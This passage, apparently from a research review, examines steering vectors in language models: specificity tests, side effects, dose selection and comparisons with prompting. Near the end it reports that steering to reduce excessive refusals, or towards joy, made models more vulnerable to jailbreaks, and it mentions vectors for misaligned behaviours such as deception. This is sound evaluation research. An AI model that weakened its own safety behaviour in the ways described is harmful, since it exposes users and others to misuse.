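Even the upper bounds are less than half the margin. Xu and Sun also tried vectors from two other methods, a trained classifier and the main direction of variation, in eight of the situations, and these fell below the margin too.

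The identical responses are useful because they don't depend on the evaluator model. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each combination of prompt and vector gave exactly one response. If the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produce the same text, any consistent evaluator must give both the same scores. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all the identical responses differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. In Qwen, about two thirds of them matched the unsteered response. This check can't replace the scores, because with 33% of responses identical, it proves only that the average size of the difference is no more than 0.67.

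A check that doesn't rely on an evaluator is valuable here because the scores are uncertain. Xu and Sun had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, score some of the responses again. The two evaluators' utilitarian scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.68, but their Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. The evaluators still agreed on which vectors fell below the margin. No people rated the responses.

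The vectors in the main experiment had little effect of any kind, which is a more serious weakness because a vector that does nothing also has a specificity of zero. In one example, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either talk to the student or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both theories, and its answers under either vector scored the same, with only small changes in wording. Three sets of vectors raised the scores for their own targets by 0.09 or 0.10 on the four situations that Xu and Sun used for development, but all three slightly lowered those scores on the held-out situations.

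The largest dose in that experiment was only a sixth to a half of the natural length, meaning the length of the average difference between the prompted activations. Xu and Sun therefore also tested larger doses:

| Dose | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Twice the natural length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Several of these results are undetermined rather than clearly below the margin. OLMo's 0.14 is above it, as is the 0.12 for OLMo vectors built from instructions that only name the theory. But in both cases both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian vector more than the utilitarian one. The 0.14 also came with too large a loss of accuracy or coherence. A small difference at the larger doses therefore remains possible, but not one close to the 0.9 that a prompt achieved in the same model.

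### What the two vectors share

The geometry of the vectors suggests why they behave so similarly. Call the Kantian vector v_K and the utilitarian vector v_U. Half their sum is the part they share, and half their difference is the part that separates them:

s = (v_K + v_U)/2

d = (v_K − v_U)/2

The Kantian vector is then s + d and the utilitarian vector is s − d. If both have length r and the cosine between them is c, the squared length of v_K − v_U is r² + r² − 2r²c, or 2r²(1 − c). Since d is half of that difference, its squared length is r²(1 − c)/2. As a fraction of the whole vector's length, the separating part is

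ρ = √((1 − c)/2)

For c = 0.87, ρ is √0.065, or about 0.25. The separating part makes up only 6.5% of the squared length, even though the two vectors are about 30 degrees apart. Adding either vector, scaled to length 10, moves the activation 9.7 units along the shared direction and about 2.5 along the separating one. If effects are proportional to the size of the push, the pair's average specificity is about a quarter of the selectivity of an equal push along the separating direction.

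The cosine similarity between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was 0.90 in Llama, 0.85 in OLMo and 0.90 in Qwen, so the part that depends on the theory makes up 5% to 8% of the squared length. At every layer, the shared part had at least six times the squared length of the theory-dependent part.

To find out what the shared part represents, Xu and Sun compared it with the effects of other prompts, including an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework and an added paragraph of non-moral text as long as the definitions. The shared part was closer to the direction for the unnamed framework than to the one for the added text. Vectors for three more ethical theories also contained it. Even the part shared by the vectors for an economic and a legal perspective had a cosine of about 0.7 with it. The vectors therefore seem to represent mainly the instruction to apply some framework, ethical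 or not.

However, adding the shared part alone moved responses towards Kantian reasoning, by a seventh to a third of the selectivity of prompting. Random vectors of the same length also moved them that way, by about a tenth, because large disturbances lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Someone who tested only a Kantian vector could therefore have mistaken general disruption for Kantian reasoning. The averaged specificity avoids this error because the shift affects both vectors in the pair.

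A vector can work even when it shares a large part with other vectors. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' occupational role vectors also had much in common, but they still elicited the specific roles in Qwen2.5-7B. Their role-specific part was at least 24% of the squared length, several times larger than the separating part of the ethical vectors. The cosine between two vectors can therefore indicate a possible problem, but confirming it requires checking the model's responses.

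### A pair that passes

Xu and Sun repeated the competing-target test with an optimistic and a pessimistic tone to check whether any pair of vectors could pass it, since failing would mean little if none could. They built these vectors in a similar way. The cosine between them was only 0.2 to 0.5, so the separating part made up 25% to 40% of the squared length.

| Measure | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
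| Selectivity of prompting for a tone | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Specificity at the natural length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Specificity at twice the natural length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At twice the natural length, the tone vectors passed the test in all three models under both evaluators, and each vector moved responses towards its own tone. So the test can detect a working pair, and adding a vector at a single layer can separate two targets. Tone is probably an easier target than a moral theory, though, because a few cheerful or gloomy words can change the score without changing the argument.

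For loyalty, the result probably depends on the competing trait. A disloyal character is an easy competitor, much like the pessimistic tone. Obedience and warmth are harder because instructions for them may have more in common with an instruction to be loyal. A vector that separates loyalty from disloyalty could still fail to separate it from obedience, so passing one test doesn't show that the vector isolates loyalty from every other trait.

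### Steering along the separating direction

If the shared part causes the trouble, one remedy is to remove it and steer with d alone, which is the same as building a vector directly from Kantian and utilitarian prompts, with no neutral prompt. At its natural length, this direction recovered only about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, no more than a random vector as long as the full framework vectors. Larger doses recovered between a quarter and four tenths before the text lost too much quality, compared with at most an eighth for random vectors of similar length.

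Steering with the direction at eight times its natural length recovered just under half of prompting's selectivity in Llama and Qwen, but text quality fell too far. In OLMo, every response ran to the length limit. The second evaluator scored some of the gains in Llama and OLMo at or below zero, so the evidence for the remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem.

For each situation, Xu and Sun also added the difference between that situation's own Kantian and utilitarian activations. This worked no better than adding the average difference from other situations, so poor averaging doesn't explain why steering recovers so little. They then replaced the activation at the last token of the neutral prompt, at every layer, with the one from the Kantian or utilitarian prompt. This gave the same next-token probabilities as the instruction, but the rest of the response recovered at most a tenth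 of prompting's selectivity.

This is likely because a model can attend to the instruction's tokens every time it generates a word. Copying one activation produces the right first word but leaves no instruction to attend to afterwards. This is a concern for any vector taken from the last token of a prompt, including those from judgement and priority prompts.

The failure may not apply to vectors built in other ways. The persona-vector pipeline contrasts opposite instructions and averages over the tokens of the responses, whereas Xu and Sun's main vectors compare a theory with a neutral prompt at a single token. Xu and Sun also worked mostly at one layer. When they tried two others, one result in Llama reached the margin at 0.09, but nearby layers did not, so it may be due to chance. They scored only the reasons in each response, so a vector could have changed the verdict without their noticing.

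### Splitting a vector into its parts

The competing-target test requires the researcher to guess which neighbouring trait might be mixed in. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, describe a way to look for candidates. They train a small sparse autoencoder on the activation differences instead of averaging them straight away. The autoencoder learns 16 directions and rebuilds each difference from about four of them. An evaluator model then describes what each direction does by comparing steered and unsteered responses.

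One experiment contrasted answers to medical research questions with answers to general instructions. The ordinary difference in means brought out a mixture of topics in Qwen2.5-7B, from immune signalling to traffic and fuel consumption. Four of the learned directions had narrower effects: cell signalling, medical treatment, disease, and framing a subject in terms of research findings. Only the last is a way of answering rather than a topic, so a researcher who wanted a "scientific style" vector would probably want that one alone.

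To measure how consistent each direction's effect was, the researchers had an evaluator model name the main concept the direction added to each of 128 responses, then computed how similar the names were. At the later of two layers in Qwen, the average similarity was 0.21 for the difference in means and 0.33 for the four learned directions. The learned directions were more consistent in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. Part of this advantage comes from selection, since the researchers kept only directions with clear and distinct effects. Random differences selected the same way also improved on the difference in means, though usually by less.

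A direction can have a consistent effect without isolating the intended trait. For example, it might add unintended warmth to every response. The method is more useful for suggesting competing traits to test. If part of a loyalty vector turns out to make the model more obedient, the next step is to build an obedience vector and run the competing-target test.

### Screening the test prompts

A vector can also look more or less specific depending on the prompts used to test it. If every test prompt involves an upset friend, a loyal answer will nearly always be a comforting one, and the scores for loyalty and warmth will rise together. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, screened their test prompts for this problem before using them in the main experiment. A set of prompts had to meet two conditions:

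- **Construct check.** Steering a behaviour changes the score for that behaviour on these prompts.
- **Discriminant check.** The change is at least 1.5 times as large as the largest change in any other behaviour.

For example, suppose a loyalty vector raises loyalty by 0.9 points on a four-point scale. If the next largest change is 0.5 points for warmth, the ratio between the two changes is 1.8 and the prompts pass. If warmth rises by 0.7 points instead, the ratio is about 1.3 and they fail. The prompts must also let the behaviour appear without naming it. A test of refusal, for instance, should include requests that a model might reasonably refuse, but no instruction to refuse.

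The 1.5 threshold is lenient, since another behaviour can still change two thirds as much as the intended one. The ratio also compares scores for different behaviours, and some scores change more easily than others, whichever vector is used. In Ong and colleagues' data, the behaviour being scored explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the behaviour being steered explained only 5% to 15%. Specificity avoids this problem because it compares two vectors on the same score. The screen is therefore a good way to reject poor prompts, but passing it is only weak evidence that a vector isolates the trait.

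Side effects were common even with screened prompts. Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours in two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B, and steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. One pattern, in which vectors made responses either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation, so a brevity vector would be a sensible extra comparison for almost any trait. However, an evaluator model produced these scores, and when one of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviours, agreement with the model met the team's standard for only four.

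The angle between two vectors is a poor substitute for these measurements. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, even with the best of several corrections. One reason is that the angle is the same whichever trait is steered, while the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Raj likewise found only a weak correlation, 0.29, between the cosine of two vectors and the effect of steering with one on the behaviour targeted by the other.

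Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how steering would affect the next few layers and, through them, a probe for each behaviour. Their method requires only unsteered text. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time. A researcher without time to test 66 neighbouring behaviours could use such predictions to choose a few to test.

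### More than one vector can do the same thing

A vector that passes every behavioural test may not be the direction the model uses for the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behavioural tests can never identify a unique vector, because infinitely many others would have the same effect.

Their proof starts from the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token. For a small dose α, adding v to an activation changes the logits by roughly αJv, where J is a table of numbers (the Jacobian) that records how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. Suppose there is a vector v₀ that leaves every logit unchanged, so Jv₀ = 0. Then

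J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ works as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

A vector that steers a trait successfully can still be unreliable for detecting it. In an invented model, the activation has two numbers, and the single logit depends only on the first number minus the second. The steering vectors (2, 1) and (3, 2) both raise the logit by 1, because they differ by (1, 1), which has no effect on it. But they can disagree when a researcher uses them to measure the trait, here loyalty, by taking their dot products with activations. The first vector gives the activation (5, 0) a score of 10 and (2, 5) a score of 9, so it ranks (5, 0) as more loyal. The second gives them 15 and 16, so it ranks (2, 5) as more loyal.

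Venkatesh and Kurapath state three assumptions: the network responds smoothly to small changes, the prompts are varied enough to reveal the trait, and at least some changes to the activation affect the output. The proof also requires that the dose be small enough for the linear formula to hold and that some direction have no effect on any logit. The last condition is the hardest to establish. A model has far more logits than numbers in an activation, so the dimensions alone don't guarantee that such a direction exists. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

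Venkatesh and Kurapath offer evidence that some directions have little effect on a model's output. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 200 prompts and found that nearly all the variation lay in 57 to 63 dimensions, out of 4,096. But 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200 dimensions of variation, however many the model uses. A direction in which activations rarely vary could also still have a large effect when the model is steered along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between low variation and little effect.

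They also tested the idea directly by adding random vectors at right angles to v. For five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, classifiers gave similar scores to responses steered with v and responses steered with the altered vector. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

The logits were far from equal, however. The random addition changed them by 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that this was 27% to 53% less than the change from replacing v with a random vector. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length makes a change √2 times as long as adding the second vector to the first, so the difference in length alone would account for a reduction of about 29%. Qwen's reductions were close to that, at 27% to 33%.

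The experiment therefore shows that many vectors can get similar scores on one trait, which is a weaker claim than the proof's. Two vectors with the same politeness score may still differ in their other effects, and scoring a competing target on the same responses could reveal the difference. If two vectors match on every score, a researcher can steer with either one but has no behavioural grounds for calling one of them the model's representation of the trait.

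## Testing whether the direction steers behaviour in use

A steering vector can outperform random directions and the vector for a competing trait and still be useless in practice. It may work only at a strength that garbles the text, or change multiple-choice answers but not longer replies. It may also have less effect than a one-line instruction to be loyal. To check whether the vector is useful, a researcher has to choose the layer and strength on one set of situations, measure the effect on another, and compare it with the effect of the instruction.

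### Choosing the layer and dose

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the situations into development cases and held-out situations, and set a minimum coherence score.
2. Steer the model on the development cases at several layers and doses, and have it write full answers.
3. Have an evaluator model score every answer for the trait and, separately, for coherence.
4. Choose the layer and dose with the highest trait score among those that reach the minimum coherence.
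5. Run that one setting on the held-out situations, alongside the unsteered model and the model with a plain instruction.

These invented scores, from 0 to 100, show a sweep for a loyalty vector at one layer:

| Situations | Condition | Loyalty | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Dose 0 | 40 | 95 |
| Development | Dose 1 | 55 | 92 |
| Development | Dose 2 | 68 | 84 |
| Development | Dose 3 | 74 | 66 |
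| Development | Dose 4 | 51 | 30 |
| Held-out | Dose 0 | 41 | 95 |
| Held-out | Dose 2 | 62 | 83 |
| Held-out | Plain instruction | 80 | 94 |

With a minimum coherence of 75, the researcher would choose a dose of 2, even though a dose of 3 scores higher for loyalty. The researcher would report a score of 62 rather than 68, which is probably too high because picking the best of several noisy scores favours settings that scored well by chance. The vector works, since it adds 21 points on the held-out situations, but the instruction adds 39 and damages the text less.

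Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, used a search of this kind for 36 writing styles. They tried two layers with doses from 1 to 5, then tried doses around the best one in steps of 0.1, with a minimum coherence of 75. They ran each setting on only five questions, so luck could easily have influenced the choice of layer and dose.

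The sweep needs several doses because the trait score usually rises and then falls. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at doses from 1 to 20. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the dose grew, while the trait score typically peaked at a low or moderate dose. This makes sense, since a reply that has collapsed into repetition can't express much of the trait. Someone who tested only a large dose could wrongly conclude that the vector had no effect.

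The best dose also depends on the number of contrast examples. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors from small sets worked best at low doses, while vectors from larger sets kept improving as the dose increased. This is probably because a small set leaves more random error in the vector, and a larger dose multiplies that error along with the trait.

Some benchmarks combine the scores into one. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the target concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

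overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores is 0 if any of the three is 0, so it gives no credit for fluent text that ignores the concept or for gibberish that mentions it. An answer that scores 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency gets 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. However, an overall score of 0 doesn't show whether the dose was too small or too large, so it's better to report the separate scores as well. Heyman and Vandeputte plot trait scores against coherence for each method, so readers can compare methods at equal coherence.

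### Forced choices, free text and behaviour

A vector that changes a model's forced choices may have little effect on its free text. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, studied the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness) in Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and briefly explained every answer. The answers gave each character a score for each trait, and the explanations served as the character's description.

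The researchers then put these descriptions in the prompt and had the model answer ten general questions. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the prompt, and averaged over the answer. Instead of taking a difference in means, they fitted the equation

s = w · a + b

where s is a trait score, a is the average activation for all characters with that score, and b is a constant. The vector w is the trait direction. This method uses the whole range of scores, from very introverted to very extraverted, instead of only two sides.

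In the forced-choice test, the model saw five extraverted and five introverted statements and picked the five that fitted it best. Its choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted as the dose of the direction from the prompt average increased. The direction from the answer average had a more gradual but less reliable effect. The direction from the last token didn't steer reliably, even though it cleanly separated adjectives that describe high and low scorers. Doses beyond 0.4, positive or negative, produced gibberish.

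The effect was much weaker outside this test. When the model described a difficult decision or replied to an unhappy customer, Frising and Balcells saw little change in the text, although they inspected the answers without scoring them. When they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, the vector had no effect on the forced choices at any dose, and the model kept picking extraverted statements even when the vector pushed it towards introversion. This is a serious limitation for developers whose prompts already describe their assistant's character.

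Other choices in the method may have weakened the vectors. Frising and Balcells added them only at the last token of the prompt, while Sauter and Schirmer got much better results by steering at every token. A direction fitted to predict scores is also suited to detecting a trait, and such directions often steer less well than a difference in means. A written persona doesn't always have a stronger effect than steering, since Gilg and colleagues could steer a persona to choose tasks that went against its prompt.

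Vectors can also change a model's self-reports without changing its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built risk-taking vectors in nine ways for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on two questionnaires and two games. In the games, the player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon, and each further card or pump offers more reward but risks losing it. An effect counted only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

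| Source of the vector | Clear effects on questionnaires | Clear effects on games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a personality or a risk-taker | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

The description vectors didn't work in the games, even at doses up to eight times the standard one. The vectors from the model's own choices had the largest effects there, but kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers switched to the other game. They seem to represent how to play a particular game more than a general taste for risk.

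The instruction vectors appear to affect both kinds of test, but much of their effect on the games came from surface cues, such as a tendency to choose larger quantities. When the researchers removed those cues from the vectors, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. Held-out situations should therefore include a different kind of task, not just new questions in the same format. For example, researchers could test a loyalty vector derived from stories about crime on a task in which staying loyal to a colleague costs money.

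### Comparing vectors with instructions

AxBench made prompting with a plain instruction a standard baseline for steering. Wu and colleagues steered two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, towards 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the test instructions and measured the result on the other half. Prompting scored 0.89 out of 2 on average, against 0.74 for the best fine-tuning method, 0.54 for the best trained steering direction and 0.24 for the difference in means. Prompting did much better in the larger model than in the smaller one, while the difference in means hardly improved. However, the difference in means was among the best methods for detecting the concepts in text.

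Newer methods have narrowed this gap:

- *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trains vectors on preferences between responses. The paper reports a much smaller gap with prompting in four sizes of Gemma model.
- Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got sparse autoencoder features close to the score of a standard fine-tuning method by selecting and labelling the features better.
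- The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) still trails prompting on AxBench, but beats it on tests of truthfulness, the Big Five and emotion in all three models tested.

The most comprehensive recent comparison favours prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. Any activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall.

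Saving computation is a weak argument for using vectors instead of prompts. Zhengxuan Wu (2025) estimates in *On representation steering* that a 400-token steering prompt adds only 0.24% to the computation for a typical 7-billion-parameter model with about 4,000 tokens of text. Resistance to attacks is a better argument. When the goal was to suppress a concept, the vectors trained on preferences withstood prompts that defeated a written instruction.

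AxBench is also an imperfect guide to steering traits. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that AxBench's concepts are often very fine-grained and that its test instructions are a general sample, not designed around those concepts. It can therefore test whether a model works a bridge into every answer, which is quite different from testing whether the model is more cautious when caution is appropriate.

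The comparison by Bas and Novak includes traits. They built each vector from opposing prompts and questions, as in the persona-vector pipeline, and added it at layer 15. The baseline was an instruction such as "You are" followed by a description of the persona. These are average trait scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Behaviour | Vector | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
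| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate or vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that vectors can change a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a person. This is plausible, but the model may matter as much as the kind of behaviour. In the study of occupational roles by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, vectors also did clearly worse than instructions in Llama 3.1 8B but were about as good overall in Qwen2.5 7B. Bas and Novak also write that persona types reached higher peak scores than personality traits in the dose sweep, but their table shows the reverse.

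Steering with the vectors also made the text less coherent and less relevant to the question. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with an instruction, while relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with an instruction. Even if a vector matches an instruction on the trait score, it is a poor substitute if half of the answer is off topic.

### Controlling intensity

Vectors have a clearer advantage when the goal is a mild or intermediate amount of a trait. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) introduced PsySET, a benchmark for steering emotions and personality. They adjusted the strength of an instruction with words such as "slightly" and "intensely", and the strength of a vector by changing the dose. The table gives results for emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. Open-text success is the share of answers in which GPT-4o recognised the intended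 emotion, and self-report success is the share of multiple-choice questions in which the model chose that emotion as its own.

| Method | Open-text success | Self-report success | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, medium intensity | 74.6% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Instruction, high intensity | 77.5% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Instruction with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Vector at two middle layers, dose 3 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 4.6 |
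| Vector at two middle layers, dose 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 3.9 |
| Vector at all layers, dose 0.8 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 1.7 |

Raising the instruction from medium to high intensity added only 3 points to the open-text success rate, while raising the vector's dose from 3 to 5 added 24. But at a success rate of about 75%, the vector's text was less coherent than the instruction's (3.9 versus 4.6). Steering at every layer gave the highest success rate, but the text was barely coherent. The useful doses were roughly 1 to 8 for steering at a few layers and 0.2 to 0.8 for steering at all of them.

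An instruction with examples pushed nearly every answer on a test of everyday situations to the maximum extraversion score of 5. A vector applied at a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on this test and on a measure of writing style, without seriously reducing text quality. A vector may therefore be more useful to a developer who wants a slightly more outgoing tutor than to one who wants the most extraverted character possible. This fits the study of simulated investors by Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, in which risk aversion rose smoothly when they increased the vector's strength but in jumps when they used instructions.

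### A loyalty vector and a questionnaire

*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) tested prompts and steering vectors on loyalty. The MFQ-30 questionnaire has 30 items about five moral concerns, and each concern gets a score from 6 to 36. Three of the six models failed an attention check, so the main comparison uses the other three.

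One persona prompt emphasised care and fairness, and another emphasised loyalty and respect for tradition. Switching between them moved the scores by 20 to 33 points. This figure adds the change in care and fairness to the change in loyalty, authority and purity, so the average change per group was 10 to 16 points, which is still large on a scale with a range of 30.

The vectors were much less successful. Andersen and Dichas built each one from a single pair of sentences, including a pair that contrasted loyalty with betrayal. These are the results for a small Gemma 4 model:

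| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Loyalty vector, dose 5 | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Loyalty vector, dose −5 | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Norwegian respondents | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

The positive dose raised loyalty by 5.7 points but authority by more than 8. The negative dose should have lowered loyalty, but raised it by 1 point. In both cases the five scores moved closer together. This effect was stronger in two Qwen models, where a dose of 5 left all five scores within 0.13 points of each other.

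A flatter profile can be mistaken for an improvement. Andersen and Dichas measured how far each model's profile was from the Norwegian average, and the negative dose cut Gemma's squared distance from 5.42 to 1.87. The drop came mainly from lower scores for care and fairness, which are unrelated to what the vector was supposed to control. Someone who wanted to make the model more typical of Norwegians could still have reported it as a success.

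The comparison isn't quite fair to vectors, though. Andersen and Dichas chose the dose using a model that had failed the attention check, and steered every model at layer 15 regardless of its depth. They also built the vector from one pair of sentences, which leaves in far more accidental wording than averaging over many pairs. The loyalty vector might have done better if they had tested a range of doses on each model and used more pairs.

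### New tasks and several traits at once

A vector tuned on short questions may fail on users' real tasks. Subbiah and colleagues built their style vectors with the persona-vector pipeline, using questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They then had Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write summaries and emails in the same styles.

The results varied widely by style even before the change of task. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest to steer in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Steering adds the same vector at every token, which suits a formal tone but is a poor match for rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines.

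Many styles became weaker in emails and especially in summaries. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred particularly badly in both models, while the tweet style became stronger. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because the researchers used a different evaluator model and scale for the new tasks. They also report no scores for a plain instruction, so the difficulty of the tasks may explain part of the loss.

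Combining vectors caused further losses. With two styles at once, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points compared with steering each style alone, depending on the model and the method of combination. Some methods kept more of the styles but made the text incoherent. The method that best protected coherence scales every vector to length 1, averages them and multiplies the result by a fixed dose:

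push = α · (v₁/‖v₁‖ + … + vₙ/‖vₙ‖)/n

With two vectors, each style gets half of the dose α, and with four it gets a quarter. If the vectors are at right angles, the length of the combined vector shrinks from α with one vector to α/2 with four. This explains why adding styles made the text more coherent but weakened each style. With four styles, most methods had no positive effect on the average style score. A larger dose might restore the styles, but the researcher would have to tune it again for every combination.

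This is a problem for anyone who wants an assistant to be loyal, cautious and altruistic at once. An instruction can name all three traits in one sentence, but the study did not test whether the model would follow it equally well.

### Side effects and attacks

Steering can change behaviour that the trait and coherence scores don't cover. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a joy vector made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to correct false claims in a question. It also made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. Instructing the model to be joyful weakened safety too, so the emotion itself may be partly responsible. An anger vector made the model's language more toxic but made it better at protecting private information, perhaps because its answers were shorter and it refused more often.

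Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew along with the intended effect as the dose increased. They also tested vectors built in English on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The vectors often still brought out the concept, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent, which a trait score alone would not have shown.

Some side effects appear only when someone attacks the model. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to reduce excessive refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Besides the intended effect, they checked general abilities, refusal of plainly harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests with a jailbreak in front. They included proper refusals of harmful requests in the examples used to build the vectors, to make the vectors less likely to weaken those refusals.

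The table shows results for the difference in means before and after steering. The first column of results is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. The other two are safety scores, where 1 is safest.

| Model | Answers harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
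| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The vector barely changed general abilities and lowered safety on plain harmful requests by at most 0.08, but with jailbreaks safety fell by 0.15 to 0.28. Someone who hadn't tested jailbreaks could reasonably have approved the vector. Four other steering methods had the same problem to varying degrees. One of them removes the vector's overlap with a direction for genuine refusals, but safety with jailbreaks still fell by 0.09 to 0.25.

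This may be because, in Qwen, a jailbreak moved the activation of a harmful request towards the region where harmless requests lie. The vector pushes activations in that region further towards answering, so it makes the model more likely to answer the disguised request as well as the harmless ones. Goyal and Daumé found a similar weakness in vectors that made models rely more on a supplied text. The steered models followed the text when it was relevant, but irrelevant text also misled them more often.

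Including jailbreak prompts in the development cases used to choose the dose might reduce the damage, though Goyal and Daumé warn that it may not protect against new attacks. They didn't test a plain instruction to refuse less, which might weaken safety just as much. Anyone using a vector to make a model less cautious should include disguised harmful requests in the held-out situations and test the instruction on them too.

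## Comparing the four designs on the same traits

No study appears to compare vectors from all four designs. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues came closest, in an experiment with nine kinds of risk-taking vector. Their methods fall into four groups, and the table matches each group with the design it most resembles. None of the methods involves asking for a judgement. The table gives median effects, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. An effect above about 3.5 counts as clear.

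| Source of the vector | Closest design | Effect on games | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions such as "Take maximum risks" | Priority, with the priority stated | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in a game of reward against risk | Person-choice or priority | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of someone who takes risks | Perspective | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | Perspective | 0.4 | 8.9 |

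All nine vectors had the same target, but their directions depended mainly on how the researchers built them. Which groups two vectors came from explained 60% of the variation in their cosine similarity, compared with 4.5% for layer depth and 0.6% for the model. When the researchers combined a vector built from the model's choices with the reverse of one built from a description, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

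Some of this separation may come from wording and reading position. In all four models, the vector from "Take maximum risks" was closer to a vector from "Always turn over many cards" than to the vector from the other kind of risk instruction. The researchers also read most descriptions on neutral text, but read choices and instructions at the point of decision. When they used the same texts as ordinary prompts, which involve no reading position, the methods ranked similarly (a correlation of 0.62), but this checks only the vectors' effects, not their directions.

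A more basic limit is that the study covers only one trait, so it can't show whether a risk-taking vector built from a description is closer to other risk-taking vectors or to a loyalty vector built from a description.

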